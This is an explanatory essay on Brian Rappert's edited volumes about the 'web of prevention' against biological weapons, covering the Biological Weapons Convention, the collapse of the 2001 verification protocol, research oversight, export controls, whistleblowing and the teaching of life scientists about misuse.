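# Brian Rappert's edited volumes on the web of prevention and biosecurity

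## The ban on biological weapons and the idea of a web of measures

A web of prevention is a set of measures against biological weapons, ranging from the conduct of individual scientists to international law, in which each measure is meant to reinforce the others. Brian Rappert, a sociologist at the University of Exeter, edited or co-edited three books on the subject between 2007 and 2010. He and his fellow editors start from the view that the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), the treaty banning these weapons, is not enough on its own.

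Rappert edited *A Web of Prevention* (2007) with Caitríona McLeish of the University of Sussex. The book covers the governance of research, and its contributors include a practising physicist, a former executive director of the US advisory board on biosecurity, several arms control specialists and the Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences. In the introduction, Daniel Feakes, Rappert and McLeish (2007) explain that because international law already bans biological weapons, attention has to go to what goes into them, including scientific knowledge. Rappert and Gould (2009), in *Biosecurity*, collected thirteen chapters on what people mean by that word and the consequences of using it. Chandré Gould was a senior researcher at the Institute for Security Studies in South Africa and had written on that country's chemical and biological weapons programme. Rappert edited *Education and Ethics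 in the Life Sciences* (2010) alone. Its eighteen contributors, from fields including virology, ethics and security studies, examine attempts in a range of countries to make scientists aware of how others could misuse their work.

All three books share some terms. Dual use means that the same knowledge, material or equipment can serve both beneficial and hostile ends. Much of what a weapons maker needs is also used daily in vaccine production, agriculture and industry. Biosafety means protecting people from dangerous biological agents, mainly from accidents, for example with an air filter that keeps a virus inside the laboratory. Biosecurity, in most of these books, means protecting the agents, and knowledge about them, from people who would misuse them, for example with a lock that keeps thieves out. Other writers use "biosecurity" quite differently, which is why one of the volumes is devoted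 to it.

### What the treaty bans

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and took effect on 26 March 1975. It was the first multilateral disarmament treaty to ban an entire category of weapons of mass destruction, according to the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Universalization Toolkit for the Biological Weapons Convention* (2026). Under Article I, member states undertake never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain biological agents or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes. The ban also covers weapons, equipment and means of delivery for using such agents in armed conflict or for other hostile purposes.

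The wording about justification is called the general purpose criterion. Whether an agent may be held depends on whether a peaceful purpose justifies that type and amount, and Article I contains no list of forbidden germs. A laboratory may keep a few vials of anthrax bacteria to test a vaccine, but a government that grows the same bacteria by the tonne would have to name a peaceful use for that much. Because the test is purpose, the ban also covers agents that nobody had made or imagined in 1972. A commentary on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2018) calls the drafting clever because the prohibition applies to any unjustified agent, "no matter how futuristic".

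The BWC's ban depends on purpose, which is much harder to observe than hardware, since a fermenter looks the same whatever its owner intends. The treaty also has no inspectors. The BWC Implementation Support Unit (2025) contrasts it with the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has an international organisation to carry it out. The BWC has only the Unit itself, a secretariat of four people. A member that suspects another of cheating can consult that member or ask the UN Security Council to investigate. Members also agreed in 1986 to exchange yearly reports, at first on four subjects. They widened the list in 1991 and revised it in 2011, and the reports now cover matters such as research laboratories, disease outbreaks and vaccine plants. The most reports submitted for a single year is 113, and about two in five members sent none that year.

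### The attempt to add inspections

In 1994 the member states created the Ad Hoc Group, which from 1995 negotiated a legally binding supplement to the treaty, known as the protocol. The negotiators modelled it on the Chemical Weapons Convention. States would declare relevant facilities, inspectors would visit, and a new international organisation would oversee both.

Feakes and colleagues point out that before the chemical treaty existed, states had a patchwork of partial arrangements against chemical weapons, and that Thomas Bernauer had described in 1993 how to extend it piece by piece, through stronger procedures for investigating alleged use, wider export controls and zones free of the weapons. Governments could have taken a similar route for biological weapons, but they chose to pursue a single big agreement and neglected other measures. Feakes and colleagues write that international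 action through the 1990s concentrated on strengthening the BWC almost to the exclusion of everything else, and that few people within governments had an overview of all the measures relevant to the problem.

By July 2001 the group's chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, had produced a compromise text. Pearson, Dando and Sims record in *Compounding the Error in Rejecting the Composite Protocol* that on 23 and 24 July delegates speaking for more than 50 of the roughly 55 negotiating states backed it as the basis for a decision. On 25 July the United States rejected it, which ended the negotiation. Donald Mahley, who led the US delegation, said in *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001) that the draft would not improve anyone's ability to verify compliance and would put national security and confidential business information at risk. He also ruled out revising it, and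 the Arms Control Association reported that Washington was "unable to support the current text, even with changes".

The United States' sole responsibility for the protocol's failure is less clear than the sequence of speeches suggests. Pearson and his co-authors were defending the text, as their title shows, and endorsing a draft as a basis for decision is not a promise to sign it. Feakes and colleagues write that a number of other states were "more quietly not in favour".

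The attacks of 11 September 2001 came seven weeks after Mahley's speech. Rich countries now feared terrorists armed with weapons of mass destruction more than they feared hostile armies, and a treaty among states has limited effect on terrorists. Many new initiatives followed. The best known is Security Council resolution 1540 of 2004, which requires every state to have and enforce laws against private groups acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

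With no protocol to negotiate, the BWC's members agreed in 2002 on a modest programme of annual meetings. This began the intersessional process, the meetings that states hold between the treaty's five-yearly review conferences. Expectations were very low, but in 2005, when the topic was codes of conduct for life scientists, 23 scientific and professional bodies took part as "guests of the meeting". Until then the forum had admitted only states and, within limits, intergovernmental organisations. Feakes, Rappert and McLeish see the annual meetings as having moved the BWC into a different mode of action. In 2006 the members agreed to continue in the same way and set up the small support unit in Geneva.

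### From deterrence to prevention

The idea of surrounding the treaty with other measures is older than the protocol's failure. Graham Pearson, the same man who later defended the protocol, was in 1993 the head of Britain's chemical and biological defence establishment at Porton Down. He argued that no arms control regime "is guaranteed to be wholly effective" and called for a "web of deterrence" with four elements:

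- comprehensive, verifiable and global arms control;
- broad monitoring and control of exports;
- effective defensive and protective measures;
- determined national and international responses to anyone who acquired or used the weapons.

The elements discourage would-be violators in different ways. Export controls make the weapon harder to get, protection makes it less useful, and the prospect of a response makes it more dangerous to own. Britain's defence ministry adopted the idea in the same year, writing of measures that restrict "potential violators' room for manoeuvre". Feakes and colleagues trace the phrase "web of deterrence" to nuclear strategy. NATO's 1967 doctrine of flexible response combined conventional and nuclear forces so that the alliance could answer any attack at a fitting level, and commentators around 1980 called the combination a "seamless web of deterrence". Pearson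 kept the Cold War assumption that the opponent would be a state planning for war.

By 2001 Pearson, now at the University of Bradford, preferred the term "web of reassurance", because conflicts had become regional or local and the public wanted to know that governments would protect it from biological weapons, whether a rogue state or a private group held them. The contents of the web changed too. Arms control became a prohibition regime at both international and national level, protection grew into preparedness, with rehearsed response plans, and the responses now ranged from diplomatic sanctions to armed intervention. The largest change was in the controls, which now covered the handling, storage and use of dangerous pathogens as well as their transfer. This extended regulation beyond exports to work inside a country's own laboratories, by people under no suspicion.

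The Red Cross went further in that direction with the appeal it launched in 2002. According to Swissinfo's *ICRC targets biological weapons*, the organisation acted because biotechnology was advancing quickly while the BWC talks had stalled. Peter Herby of its legal division said the world could not "afford the luxury of waiting". In its own publication, the ICRC complained that those able to help "too often focus on only one aspect", such as the treaty, biosafety rules, disease surveillance or counter-terrorism, and seldom act together. It centred the appeal on a "web of prevention" and addressed it to governments, scientists, industry and civil society. Much of the initiative was raising awareness among life scientists, whom Pearson's 1993 list did not mention.

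The ICRC explained the web by comparing it to fire prevention. Building codes, smoke alarms, drills and laws against arson each fail from time to time, so a sensible town uses them all. A committee of the US National Academies used the same comparison in 2006 when it called for a "web of protection". The committee was concerned about the malevolent use of new technologies. It could not envisage any "silver bullet" against such use, and it described its recommendations as "complementary and synergistic".

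In a later statement to BWC members, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) still spoke of the web of prevention as a responsibility shared by politicians, soldiers, scientists, doctors and the biotechnology industries, while placing the overarching obligation on states.

### Webs, regimes and networks

Scholars of international relations already used the word "regime" for the many rules that address one problem. In 1982, Stephen Krasner defined a regime as a set of principles, norms, rules and decision-making procedures, explicit or implicit, around which actors' expectations converge in a given area of international relations. Julian Perry Robinson first applied the concept to chemical and biological weapons in 1985. A regime can include far more than a treaty. The regime against chemical and biological weapons includes the Australia Group, a set of like-minded countries that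 coordinate their export controls, and the UN Secretary-General's power to investigate alleged attacks.

Feakes and colleagues doubt that the concept still fits, because it remains largely centred on states. A network links governments with companies, scientific bodies and campaigning organisations, on the reasoning that no participant has all the resources needed. They give two modest examples. The European Union chose a small Geneva organisation, the BioWeapons Prevention Project, to run an outreach programme on the treaty. In 2006 the UN Secretary-General proposed a forum on biotechnology for governments, industry, scientists and the public, but nobody had set it up when the book went to press.

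A regime is roughly a set of shared rules, a network is a set of relationships, and a web is a set of measures. Rappert and his two co-authors consider the choice of name "largely immaterial" so long as the elements are in place and can manage a problem that is likely to grow more complex. That seems right for these three terms, since all of them rest on the idea that no single solution exists. The choice between "web of deterrence" and "web of prevention" matters more, because governments deter enemies, whereas prevention requires something of microbiologists who have no enemy.

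People disagreed from the start about whether scientists should accept that request. The 2007 introduction opens with a 2006 exchange in the *Guardian*. Martin Rees, then president of the Royal Society, wanted scientists to forgo risky or unethical experiments and resist threatening applications of their work. Ross Anderson, a professor of security engineering at Cambridge, called the worldwide surveillance and regulation he saw in this proposal "foolish and wicked". He argued that natural diseases kill millions, and that if Western universities turned away Sudanese students of pathology, Sudan would lack capable health services when the next virus appeared. His objection is strong against measures that withhold training or technology, but much weaker against teaching scientists about misuse or asking them to think before they publish.

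### The treaty in late 2026

Membership of the BWC has grown since the protocol failed. The convention had 143 parties in July 2001, according to USINFO (2001), a US government news service, and has 189 now. Comoros and Kiribati were the latest to join, in 2025. Egypt, Haiti, Somalia and Syria have signed without ratifying. Chad, Djibouti, Eritrea and Israel have done neither.

Strengthening the treaty has gone more slowly. The 2022 review conference created a working group, open to all members, to recommend measures on seven topics: international cooperation, scientific developments, transparency, compliance and verification, national implementation, assistance to states under attack, and institutional arrangements. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the conference, said in a United Nations transcript that it broke "a 21-year-old deadlock". But the group decides by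 consensus, and members had hoped to finish at its December 2025 session, which closed without a final report, according to CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025).

Richard Guthrie, who follows the talks day by day, described the next-to-last session in CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). When it ended on 21 August 2026, delegates had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5 per cent of the draft text. This figure overstates their progress, because agreement on any paragraph lapses if the whole report fails. Guthrie named Iran and Russia as the two delegations that had raised objections in recent sessions, though by his account the United States also held out on several points, including whether verification measures might be legally binding. Transfer controls are the hardest issue. Importing countries want a way to challenge refusals to sell them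 equipment and materials, while exporting countries insist on their sovereign right to refuse. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) also describes this question as deeply contested, but reports progress on a proposed body to review scientific developments. The group's last scheduled session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026, and its report is due at the review conference of 2027. Bencini warned that the process "risks imploding" without agreement.

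The BWC still has no inspectors and no organisation to send them, the gap from which Rappert and his co-editors began, and success in December would not by itself provide either. In the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), which delegates have since revised, the chairman proposed two standing mechanisms, one for scientific advice and one for cooperation. He also proposed three more staff in Geneva and encouragement for voluntary codes of conduct and ethics teaching. On verification, he proposed a further working group that would report to the review conference after next, in 2032. In August 2026 delegates were still negotiating what that group should be allowed to discuss.

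## The measures in the web and the case for combining them

The Biological Weapons Convention binds governments, but much of the work that could contribute to a weapon goes on in universities and companies. *A Web of Prevention* therefore looks mainly at scientists, their employers and funders, journal editors and the officials who license exports. Its contributors disagree about how much some of these people can achieve.

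### Codes of conduct

Ronald Atlas, a microbiologist at the University of Louisville, and Margaret Somerville, an ethicist at McGill University, argue for codes of ethics. Somerville and Atlas (2005) had already proposed one, modeled on the Hippocratic oath, in the *Science* article *Ethics: A Weapon to Counter Bioterrorism*. Under this code, life scientists were to do no harm, restrict access to agents that could serve as weapons, and alert the authorities or the public to work likely to contribute to bioterrorism. BioEdge's *Scientists need code of ethics in an age of terror* lists the objections they foresaw, including that a code would not work, that it would shut down science, and that scientists were already ethical.

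In their 2007 chapter, as Feakes and colleagues summarise it, they value codes for prompting ethical reflection, establishing agreed standards and encouraging deliberation. Codes can do this for a scientist who has never thought about misuse, but they have little influence on one who intends it. Elisa Harris, an arms control specialist at the University of Maryland, separates ethical codes and codes of conduct, which set standards and give guidance, from codes of practice, which lay down enforceable rules. Harris (2007), in *Dual Use Biotechnology Research*, complains that almost all the discussion concerned codes that nobody could enforce.

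Brian Martin, an Australian academic who has studied the suppression of dissent for decades, is harsher on codes. Martin (2007) found virtually no research on whether they work. He could recall only one whistleblowing case in which a code mattered, and in that case an engineer who had spoken out faced a charge of violating it. He also notes that engineers' codes have not stopped engineers from designing land mines and nuclear weapons. But a lack of research does not show that codes fail, and Martin accepts that drafting one may be useful if it involves intense discussion, which is close to what Atlas and Somerville claim.

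### Whistleblowing

Several of the proposed codes ask scientists to report suspicious work, and Martin's chapter describes what happens to those who do. An employee who discovers a rogue experiment, or a defensive programme drifting towards offence, usually trusts managers or an official agency to look into it. In Martin's experience, they often punish the employee instead, through ostracism, punitive transfer, dismissal or referral to a psychiatrist. Laws against reprisals help little, because an employer can present a dismissal as a restructuring, outspend a single employee in court and drag the case out for years. Even if the whistleblower wins compensation, the original problem may go unaddressed because the dispute has shifted to the employee's treatment.

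Martin cites figures that suggest official channels rarely help whistleblowers. In fiscal 1995 the US Office of Special Counsel, which receives disclosures from federal employees, forwarded two out of 333 for investigation. Between 1994 and September 2002 whistleblowers lost 74 of the 75 cases that the federal appeals court decided on their merits. William De Maria found that whistleblowers felt helped in fewer than one in ten approaches to official bodies. The figures don't measure how many complaints were sound, and they may leave out employees whose managers simply fixed the problem. Martin knows of few prominent cases involving biological weapons, but he assumes that suppression is about as common in that field as in other sciences.

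Martin recommends that workers develop the skills to speak out. Before doing so, they should collect about ten times as many documents as seem necessary, summarize the case on a single page, and look for allies among trusted colleagues, campaigners and journalists. It is safest to find another job first. Managers could teach these skills to their staff, but Martin does not expect them to. In *Don't blow the whistle!*, Martin (2025) still holds that official protection often fails and that workers would do better to develop skills.

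### Research oversight

Reviewing planned experiments is meant to prevent harm before there is anything to report. The American debate about such review took shape around a National Academy of Sciences committee led by the biologist Gerald Fink, which reported in October 2003. The Fink Committee observed that existing rules protected laboratory workers and the environment from pathogens, or kept unauthorised people away from them, but that very little stopped legitimate research from itself leading to something destructive. It named seven kinds of "experiments of concern", such as those that would make a vaccine ineffective or a pathogen more transmissible, and wanted local biosafety committees to review them in advance.

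The US government responded in 2004 by creating the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity. In an April 2007 draft, a working group of the board proposed that individual researchers judge the dual use potential of their own work. Harris objects that researchers want their projects to go ahead and are unlikely to have the security expertise to recognise the risks. She also faults the board's approach because it leaves out classified research and private laboratories without federal money, lacks the force of law, and applies only in the United States. About 60 per cent of the nearly 14,000 manuscripts that the American Society for Microbiology's journals received in 2002 had authors from outside the country.

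Harris and her Maryland colleagues had published an alternative in 2003, the Biological Research Security System. It would license scientists and laboratories and require independent peer review of relevant projects before they start, whether in a university, a company or a government facility. Reviewers would work through set questions, such as whether a harmless strain could give the same result, whether the agent already exists in nature, and whether there are significant obstacles to using the results to make a more dangerous pathogen. A project's level of risk would determine who reviews it. The Maryland centre also commissioned a survey of articles published between 2000 and mid-2005 to estimate how many American facilities and scientists each level would affect.

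| Level of concern | Reviewer | Example | US facilities | US scientists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme | Global authority | Work with an eradicated agent such as smallpox | 12 | 185 |
| Moderate | National authority | Making a listed pathogen more transmissible | 14 | 133 |
| Potential | Local committee | Most other work with listed pathogens | 231 | 2,119 |
| More than one level | Several bodies | Mixed projects | 53 | 137 |

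Under 1 per cent of American publications on bacteria, viruses or prions would have needed review. Harris calls the figures rough and thinks the local numbers could be too low by 100 or more, but the burden still looks light.

The Maryland proposal has weak points at the local and global levels. Local committees would do most of the oversight, and Harris herself cites evidence that such committees do poorly. In 2004 a watchdog group, the Sunshine Project, reported that scores of American biotechnology companies had no registered biosafety committee, and that many registered committees never met or issued blanket approvals. Making the rules legally binding might fix some of these problems. The system also needs a global authority, and none exists. The nearest precedent is a World Health Organization committee that approves smallpox research at two sites. To create a global authority, the governments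 that failed to agree on inspections in 2001 would have to agree on something broader. Thomas Holohan, a former executive director of the US advisory board, assesses the proposal in the book's next chapter.

Harris accepts that the measures could be adopted in stages. She points to three British funders, the Medical Research Council, the Wellcome Trust and the Biotechnology and Biological Sciences Research Council, which announced in September 2005 that applicants and reviewers would have to consider whether proposed research could be misused. National rules could then spread among like-minded countries.

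### Scientific advice and export controls

Scientists can also advise the diplomats. The Royal Society's chapter gives the conclusions of an international workshop in September 2006 that looked for the scientific developments most relevant to the BWC before that year's review conference. Catherine Rhodes and Malcolm Dando examine options for a scientific advisory panel. Such advice can keep the 1972 treaty up to date with biology, but it does not oblige governments to do anything. Twenty years after the workshop, member states were still negotiating a permanent advisory body.

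Export controls restrict supply, and the main forum for coordinating them is the Australia Group, which first met in Brussels in 1985. Pearls and Irritations' *The Australia Group at 40* recalls that national controls had until then varied between countries, so buyers could easily get round them. The group has since grown from 15 countries to 42 countries and the European Union. Its members license exports against common lists. The WTO's *Australia Group* explains that this should prevent buyers from exploiting differences between countries' rules.

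Harris reports in *Dual-Use Threats*, a later survey of the field, that the lists grew from 53 human and animal pathogens and ten toxins in 1992 to 90 pathogens and 19 toxins by about 2016. Members also control unlisted items if they have information that a buyer may want them for weapons, and they consult one another before approving a sale that a fellow member has refused. UN inspectors showed the need for such controls after the 1991 Gulf War, when they confirmed that materials and equipment from Western companies had helped Iraq to make biological weapons.

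Robert Mathews argues in the 2007 volume that licensing based on these lists is an essential part of the web. Jez Littlewood asks in his chapter whether export controls form a boundary to international science. Harris points out that there are physical limits to what these controls can do. Microbes multiply, so a small seed stock is enough to grow more. Most dangerous agents also occur in nature, gene synthesis equipment has become widely available, and information crosses borders without a shipment.

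### Secrecy, and where the measures conflict

Governments can also try to withhold the information. In his chapter, Brian Balmer warns that undue censorship and excessive secrecy can quickly follow. He examines the old British biological weapons programme, where officials built up, lost and restored secrecy, partly through rumour and gossip. In a later study of the programme, he describes how secrecy operated as routine and mundane, but finds that much more than bureaucracy was at stake in classifying documents.

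Secrecy also hinders the other measures. Because the US advisory board's remit excludes classified research, classifying a project removes it from the board's oversight. Secrecy can also silence insiders. Martin describes how Richard Levernier, a nuclear security specialist, lost his security clearance after warning that American plans for defending nuclear plants ignored suicide attacks. Four years later an official body ruled the retaliation illegal but had no power to restore his clearance. Closed laboratories also increase suspicion between states, which the BWC's yearly reports are supposed to reduce.

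To limit the damage, the Maryland proposal allows restrictions on research results only when five conditions are all met. Three of the conditions are that the information would soon give a weapons maker a significant capability, that it is not already available from an unsecured source, and that withholding it would not seriously hamper those responsible for public health.

The *Guardian* exchange between Martin Rees and Ross Anderson was about the same conflict. Rees argued that biological and computing expertise would soon be "accessible to millions" and that using it, unlike making nuclear weapons, would not require a large special-purpose facility. One person could then cause widespread disruption "through error or terror". He concluded that some doors science can open should stay shut, and that scientists alone should not decide which. Anderson, who feared for the training of Sudanese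 pathologists, answered that a scientist's job is "to shine light in the darkness", even if that means an occasional burnt finger. Feakes and colleagues reply that their web is not meant to block out all light.

Anderson's image is weaker than his point about public health, because a burnt finger hurts only the person holding the candle, while the harm Rees feared would fall on other people. But Rees's premise is also a problem for parts of the web. If the danger is a single person with ordinary equipment, controls on the sale of large fermenters will do little to reduce it.

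### The argument for combining them

The case for a web rests on three premises. One is that no single measure is sufficient. Atlas and Somerville (2007) say this outright about ethics and law in *Life Sciences or Death Sciences*, and the weaknesses described above support it. The starkest evidence is the Soviet Union, which joined the BWC and then expanded its weapons programme until, at its peak, some 65,000 people worked in it.

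Another premise is that the ingredients of a weapon are also used in ordinary science, so the people who work with, trade, transport, finance and regulate them all have to take part in prevention. The Soviet case supports this too, since much of the programme was housed in publicly known institutes that also did pharmaceutical and other civilian research.

The remaining premise, that the measures reinforce one another, is much less secure, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that three barriers each stop half of all attempts to make a weapon. If they work independently, the share that gets through is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5 per cent. If all three fail on the same cases, 50 per cent get through, and two of the barriers add nothing. If each catches what the others miss, the figure can fall to zero. Feakes and colleagues want measures that strengthen one another, which in this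 example amounts to hoping that fewer than 12.5 per cent of attempts get through.

Soviet scientists who defected made up for the treaty's lack of inspectors by revealing what it had no means of detecting. They spoke out after leaving, as Martin would advise. But a government that runs a secret programme also appoints the reviewers, issues the export licences and punishes people who talk, so in such a country most of the web fails at once. The calculation also assumes that every attempt must pass all three barriers, but someone who isolates a bacterium from soil never applies for an export licence.

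A weak barrier can still be worth having. *Securing Life Sciences Research in an Age of Terrorism*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, concedes that terrorists may obtain agents from nature or abroad, yet it defends American limits on who may possess them as a contribution to "a web of protection". That is reasonable if the limits stop people whom other measures would miss.

### The mousepox study

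In February 2001, Australian researchers looking for a way to control mouse populations reported that they had unexpectedly produced a mousepox virus that killed even some vaccinated mice. The work alarmed people outside the field because mousepox is related to smallpox.

Hardly any of the measures in the web applied to the mousepox experiment. The BWC did not forbid the research, because pest control is a peaceful purpose. Export officials had no shipment to inspect. A code against helping weapons makers would not have applied to people who had no such aim, and a whistleblower would have had nothing hidden to expose. Biosafety rules dealt with keeping the virus in the laboratory. The journal published the paper, and an American scientist, Mark Buller, later built on it to make a deadlier version of the virus. These measures all failed because they addressed hostile intent or accidental exposure,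 while the danger here came from the result of the research.

Prior review might have done better, depending on the categories it used. The Fink Committee's categories describe what an experiment would achieve, so a team that does not foresee a dangerous outcome may see nothing to declare. The Maryland categories also name techniques and cover relatives of the most dangerous agents, so the study would probably have gone to a national authority whatever the researchers expected. The reviewers might still not have foreseen the result. The study helped persuade the National Academy of Sciences to look into oversight, which led to the Fink Committee.

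### What formal review has stopped

Journals are the last place where a result can be stopped before it becomes public. In the 2010 volume, *Education and Ethics in the Life Sciences*, Rappert gave evidence that they stop almost nothing. Apparently no journal had rejected a paper on security grounds, and editors across all the Nature journals sent only about 15 papers for special review in 2005 and 2006. This could mean that reviewers are too lenient or that dangerous papers are rare, and the Maryland survey gives some support to the second explanation. Either way, journal review comes after the experiment, when several people already know the result.

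Scientists' own judgement may lead to more changes. In a 2007 survey of 10,000 members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), one in six respondents said they had changed their work because of concern about misuse. But only 16 per cent completed the questionnaire, and people who worry about misuse were probably more likely to answer. If nobody else had changed anything, the share among all 10,000 would be below 3 per cent, which is still over 250 people. Some of them may have dropped research that was safe and useful.

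The best-known test of formal review came soon afterwards, in December 2011, when the US advisory board asked two journals to withhold details of studies on making bird flu spread between mammals. The board reversed itself in March 2012 after seeing revised manuscripts, and both papers appeared that year. On 29 March 2012, the US government issued an oversight policy. The trade publication DomPrep notes that the policy was narrow, covering seven categories of experiment and 15 agents and toxins. *Governance of Dual Use Research in the Life Sciences* (Revill, Husbands and Bowman, 2018) records a 2018 workshop at which the American law professor Alta Charo said that no single international institution had the mandate and capacity to oversee dual use biotechnology.

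### American policy since May 2025

In May 2025, the United States began moving from reviewing risky pathogen research towards prohibiting it. An executive order from President Trump told the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and other funders to pause or review projects that might involve "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning experiments that give a pathogen new properties, such as spreading more easily or killing more often. A permanent policy, the *U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, followed on 28 July 2026. *NIH Announces Policy to Prohibit Gain-of-Function Research* (Salgado, 2026) quotes the NIH director, Jay Bhattacharya, calling it a "paradigm shift in federal oversight".

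*美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), from the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, describes the new US policy on high-risk pathogen research. The policy appears to cover all pathogens instead of a fixed list. It bars federal funding for seven kinds of research, including work that could make a pathogen more transmissible or better at evading immunity, and the revival of extinct pathogens such as the 1918 influenza virus. Under the Maryland system, a global authority could have approved such revivals. The US policy also bars funding for "mirror life", hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of life's normal molecules. Violators can lose their grants and be ineligible for new federal life science funding for up to five years.

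The policy does part of what Harris wanted in 2007. Researchers and universities must still identify risky projects themselves, but an independent board will replace the funding agency in assessing those that might fall under the ban. It is hard to tell which projects the ban covers. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long favoured stricter rules, thinks the policy could prove too lax or too strict in practice. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, sees it as an attempt to discourage all research on infectious disease. Martonicz (2026), in *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?*, reports that experts fear limits on carefully regulated work will weaken preparedness for outbreaks.

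The record so far partly supports the critics. Forty projects have been suspended since 2025, and about half of them concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Agencies had 120 days from July to issue detailed guidance, and much depends on how they define the banned categories. Like earlier American rules, these are tied to federal funding. The administration wants Congress to pass legislation covering privately funded laboratories.

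## Teaching life scientists about misuse

Rules that rely on researchers to identify risky projects work only if the researchers know what to look for. Education is meant to teach them this, and Rappert worked on it more than on any other measure. The University of Exeter's *Online Publications Related to Education Engagements with the Life Sciences* lists his writing on education, from a 2005 briefing paper on codes of conduct with Malcolm Dando of the University of Bradford to a 2012 article on the ethics of dual use with Louise Bezuidenhout.

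*Education for the Life Sciences* (Rappert 2007), a chapter in the first of the three volumes, covers teaching life scientists about misuse. Rappert returned to the subject in his introduction to *Education and Ethics in the Life Sciences*, where he asks what scientists should learn and why, which of them should learn it, who should teach them, and how the teachers can reach them.

How life scientists should be taught about misuse depends on the purpose. If they only have to know the law, an administrator can explain the BWC and the national rules in an hour. If they are to judge whether an experiment should go ahead, they need difficult cases, time to argue, and a teacher who knows enough biology to follow the discussion. Undergraduates are easy to reach because they have compulsory classes, but most of them will never run a laboratory. The heads of laboratories decide which experiments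 to do, but they are harder to reach because they don't take classes or exams. Few potential teachers have both laboratory experience and much knowledge of arms control.

### What education could do

Rappert edited a book in favour of education, but he gives a lot of space to doubts about it. His introduction describes several roles that education can play, some of them unflattering.

Teaching life scientists about misuse can be a prerequisite for other measures. A code that tells scientists to report worrying results is useless if they can't recognize one. The same is true of a system in which researchers assess their own projects, like the one the US advisory board drafted in 2007. This is the strongest argument for teaching, but it is a limited one, because scientists who know the code may still ignore it.

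Education that assumes scientists are unconcerned because nobody has told them the facts will not necessarily persuade all of them. Some know the facts and still think the danger is remote, or think natural disease is far more urgent, as Ross Anderson did in his exchange with Martin Rees.

Teaching about misuse could help scientists who might contribute to a weapon without meaning to, or who might notice what a colleague is doing. A seminar is unlikely to deter someone who has already decided to make a weapon, and it might even give them ideas, but such people are far fewer.

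When something is called a social problem, sociologists ask who succeeded in presenting it as one. Biologists are unaware of many treaties. Their ignorance of the Biological Weapons Convention is a failing only if the danger of misuse is as serious as the people teaching them believe, and those people usually work on it professionally.

Another objection is that teaching diverts attention from binding measures. Governments that cannot agree on inspections can easily agree that scientists should learn more, since that costs little and commits them to nothing. Education cannot have displaced the protocol, which collapsed in 2001, before education had any prominence in the BWC's meetings. But it may have made it easier for governments to go without a replacement.

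Scientists can also help uphold the treaty. Without inspectors, the people most likely to notice a change of purpose are those who work with the agents every day. If Martin is right about how whistleblowers are treated, a course that teaches scientists to report their suspicions should also teach them how doing so may harm them.

Teaching scientists about misuse might lead them to ask for better rules or set up their own reviews. It could just as well produce organised opposition, because a teacher who starts a real discussion doesn't control what the participants conclude.

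Finally, education can recruit people into somebody else's agenda. A scientist who attends a seminar just to listen may leave with new duties devised by security officials, such as watching colleagues or consulting the police. This concern is hard to dismiss because it applies even to teaching that works. The best answer is probably to let the audience dispute the agenda, which is easier in a discussion than in a lecture.

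### What scientists knew

Rappert and Dando tested scientists' awareness through seminars, beginning with 15 British universities. They presented cases and asked participants questions, so each session was both a lesson and research. They found little awareness of the Biological Weapons Convention or of dual use. In most groups, fewer than 10 per cent had heard of the mousepox study, by then the standard example in policy debates about dangerous research.

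They also found little sign that participants regarded biological weapons as a substantial threat, or thought that research like their own added to it. This apparent lack of concern is different from not having heard of a treaty. It could come from ignorance or be a considered opinion, and each would need a different remedy.

The seminars later reached 16 countries and more than 110 university departments. This is a large number for such a project, but the audiences were not a random sample of life scientists. People interested in the subject were presumably more likely to attend, so awareness among life scientists overall would be even lower. The mousepox figure also describes groups rather than individuals, so it does not give the share of British biologists who knew of the study.

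Giulio Mancini and James Revill, two contributors to the 2010 volume, surveyed 142 life science degree courses at 57 universities in 29 countries. They found some reference to biosecurity in 26 per cent of the courses, to dual use in 20 per cent, and to biological weapons or arms control agreements in only 15 per cent. Three of the universities had a specific module on biosecurity, and it was optional at all three.

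Counting references sets a low standard, since one slide in a three-year degree would qualify. The figure for biosecurity may also overstate how much universities teach about misuse, because in some countries the word has more to do with farm pests or laboratory safety than with weapons. However, some teaching may go uncounted, since a lecturer may discuss the mousepox virus every year without putting it in the course description. Even with a generous allowance for this, most students in these courses could graduate without hearing that a treaty governs the misuse of their subject. Optional modules would do little for these students, because those who choose them already care about misuse.

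The two sets of results support each other because they come from different methods. Both date from before 2010, so they cannot show how much scientists know today.

### Seminars, laws and role-play

The national cases in *Education and Ethics in the Life Sciences* show how differently countries taught life scientists about misuse. In Australia, the effort described in the book consisted of four one-hour seminars. A busy department will give an outside speaker about an hour, which is enough to explain the BWC and discuss one or two experiments. Such seminars are an easy way to start, but they reach only the people who attend, and leave them to decide what to do with what they learned.

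Israel worked from the top down. National bodies considered the question of biological research and terrorism, and in 2008 the parliament passed a law that regulated research on dangerous disease agents and set up a council to oversee it. Teaching there could build on duties that institutions already had, because a university that needs permission to keep a pathogen has a reason to make sure its staff take the teaching seriously.

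Israel's approach looks more likely to reach the scientists working with the most dangerous agents. But it depends on conditions that many countries lack, including a fairly small number of institutions and a government with a strong interest in security. People required to attend may also learn only how to fill in the forms. Neither case includes a comparison group, so it is not possible to tell whether either country's approach changed how its scientists behaved.

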